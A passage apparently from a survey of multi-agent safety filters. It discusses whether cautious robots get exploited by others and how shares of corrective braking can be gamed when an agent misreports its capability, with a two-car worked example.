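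There is also evidence that others do not always exploit a cautious agent. Work on robots in crowds relies on people making room for them. *L2B*, for instance, lets its robot address pedestrians so that they clear a path. In a team with a common objective, like the one Li and Azizan study, nobody gains by exploiting a partner. If the filter is a true worst-case filter, a pushy neighbour can delay the agent without making it unsafe.

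Shares offer less protection, because an agent that exceeds its share can cause a collision. An agent can also gain by lying. Suppose two identical cars can each brake at 8 m/s² and need 8 m/s² between them. Under the rule that maximizes the smallest braking reserve, each brakes at 4. If car 1 claims it can brake at only 4, it brakes at 2 and car 2 at 6. Inspectors could check a car's brakes, but not how much an agent minds slowing down. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (2026) addresses allocation that depends on preferences only the agents know.
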